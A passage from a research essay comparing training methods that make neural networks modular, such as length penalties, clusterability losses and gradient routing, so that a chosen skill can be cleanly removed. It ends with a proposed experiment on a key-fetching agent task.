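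*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the result to single attention heads across the whole range of training text, but describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy. One cause of the compensation is that some later neurons partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of the correct answer and a later layer then subtracts 1. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4.

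Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, so a developer who tests neurons one at a time may overlook part of the skill. A length penalty could help if it leaves two strips with no connections between them, because then no signal from the first can trigger compensation in the second, except where they meet at the output. But separate strips can still do the same job, as the three branches of the addition network seem to. In that case, cutting out one strip leaves part of the skill in the others, even without compensation.

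Nobody appears to have published a relearning test of a network trained with a length penalty. Such a test would need to let pruned connections grow back, since someone with a copy of the weights could do that or add new neurons. Soligo and colleagues kept the pruned connections at zero during further training. Doing the same in a relearning test could make the removal look more permanent than it is.

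### Clusters without positions

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, train for separate clusters without giving neurons positions. They divide each chosen layer into equal blocks before training, in an arbitrary way, and measure how much of the squared weight stays inside the blocks:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same block}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} - \lambda C$$

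The developer therefore chooses the boundaries, but training determines what each block does. A random division into two blocks gives C = 0.5. In a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best division the researchers' search found had a C of only about 0.6. With the new term in the loss, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly, and C reached 1 in every component.

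Golechha and colleagues tested what the blocks did in an image classifier by switching off one block at a time, and then all blocks but one. The first test shows whether a block is necessary for recognizing a category, and the second whether it is sufficient. One block was both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly recognized ships but also helped recognize airplanes and birds, so deleting it to remove ships would damage those categories too. A developer could remove a particular category without damaging others only if that category happened to have its own block.

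The results for GPT-2 small are less useful for removal. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with four blocks per layer, then kept only one block active at a time. For about 30% of samples, the ordinary model was wrong whichever block was active. For the clustered model, this was true of only about 1%. They take this as a sign of specialization. But in the clustered model, often only one block failed on a sample when active alone, so any of the other three was enough. That looks more like redundancy, and deleting one block would leave the skill in place.

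Park and colleagues proposed a design called MONET in 2024. According to Golechha and colleagues, the model learns during training which experts should handle which kinds of input, without anyone assigning the tasks. A developer would still have to identify which experts handle the target skill. The experts also may not divide neatly by skill, since the two experts in the Diamond and Ghost agent did not reliably divide by goal without routing.

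### Using labels and penalties together

Cloud and colleagues had already combined the two approaches in their digit autoencoder. They routed digits 0–4 to the first half of its code and 5–9 to the second, and added an L1 penalty and a penalty on correlations between the halves. The table shows a new decoder's error when reconstructing each set of digits from the second half alone. A clean separation would give a high error for 0–4 and a low one for 5–9.

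| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither routing nor penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing with L1 only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Only routing with L1 separated the digits. The penalties alone made both sets slightly harder to reconstruct. With routing alone, the second half was of little use for reconstructing either set. Routing without penalties also failed to separate the digits when each set had its own decoder during training, but then the second half held enough information to reconstruct both sets.

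On a harder image task, Cloud and colleagues found that the L1 penalty improved the separation, but that routing caused most of it and also caused the loss of accuracy. *Selective modularity* warns that L1 may raise a model's final loss and suggests looking for other penalties, such as one based on how activations vary together.

A length penalty is another candidate. Labels could assign virology to one corner of the layout, and the penalty could weaken connections between that corner and the rest. But the penalty might also make other skills depend on nearby virology neurons instead of separate ones, and deleting the corner would then damage those skills.

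### A fair test of the two routes

No published experiment appears to test both methods on the same task. Soligo and colleagues point out that gradient routing needs the developer to specify both the data and the parameters, but they compare the methods only in words.

The key task could test this account directly, with fetching the second key as the skill to remove. One version would place the keys at random, as before, so dividing the network by axis, which gives the lowest length penalty, would cut across both skills. A second version would always start the first key in the agent's row and the second in its column. Fetching the first key would then need only horizontal moves and fetching the second only vertical ones, so the division by axis would match the skills. If the account is right, the length penalty should allow a clean removal in the second version but not in the first, while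 gradient routing should work in both.

Every method except filtering should get the same number of labelled episodes. Nainani separates BIMT into L1, the length penalty and swapping, and the experiment should test each separately to find out which help.

| Training | Use of the labelled episodes |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Choosing neurons to delete after training |
| L1 | Choosing neurons to delete after training |
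| L1 and length penalty | Choosing a module after training |
| L1, length penalty and swaps | Choosing a module after training |
| Clusterability | Choosing a block after training |
| Gradient routing | Directing updates during training |
| Gradient routing, length penalty and swaps | Directing updates during training |
| Filtering with complete labels | Leaving out all episodes with the second key as target |

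The experimenter should choose what to delete using one set of episodes and measure the result on another, because picking the module that looks best on the test episodes would exaggerate the cut's success. The cuts being compared should be the same size and use the same replacement values. The experimenter should also make a random cut among the active neurons of each network for comparison. Collateral damage should include any performance lost to the training method itself, measured against a network trained without the penalty.

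The relearning test would come after any repair. It would retrain the output weights first and then the whole network, with pruned connections allowed to grow back. The filtered network would show how quickly an agent that has never fetched the second key learns to do so.

The experimenter would then try to remove the first key instead, which nobody had labelled during training, to test the length penalty's main advantage. The penalized networks would need only a new search, while the routed ones would probably need retraining. But if choosing neurons in the ordinary network worked just as well, the assigned positions would not have helped with the removal.

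With ten runs of each method and 6 million frames per run, one version of the task would take 480 million frames. That is about one and a half times the number Cloud and colleagues used to train a single agent.
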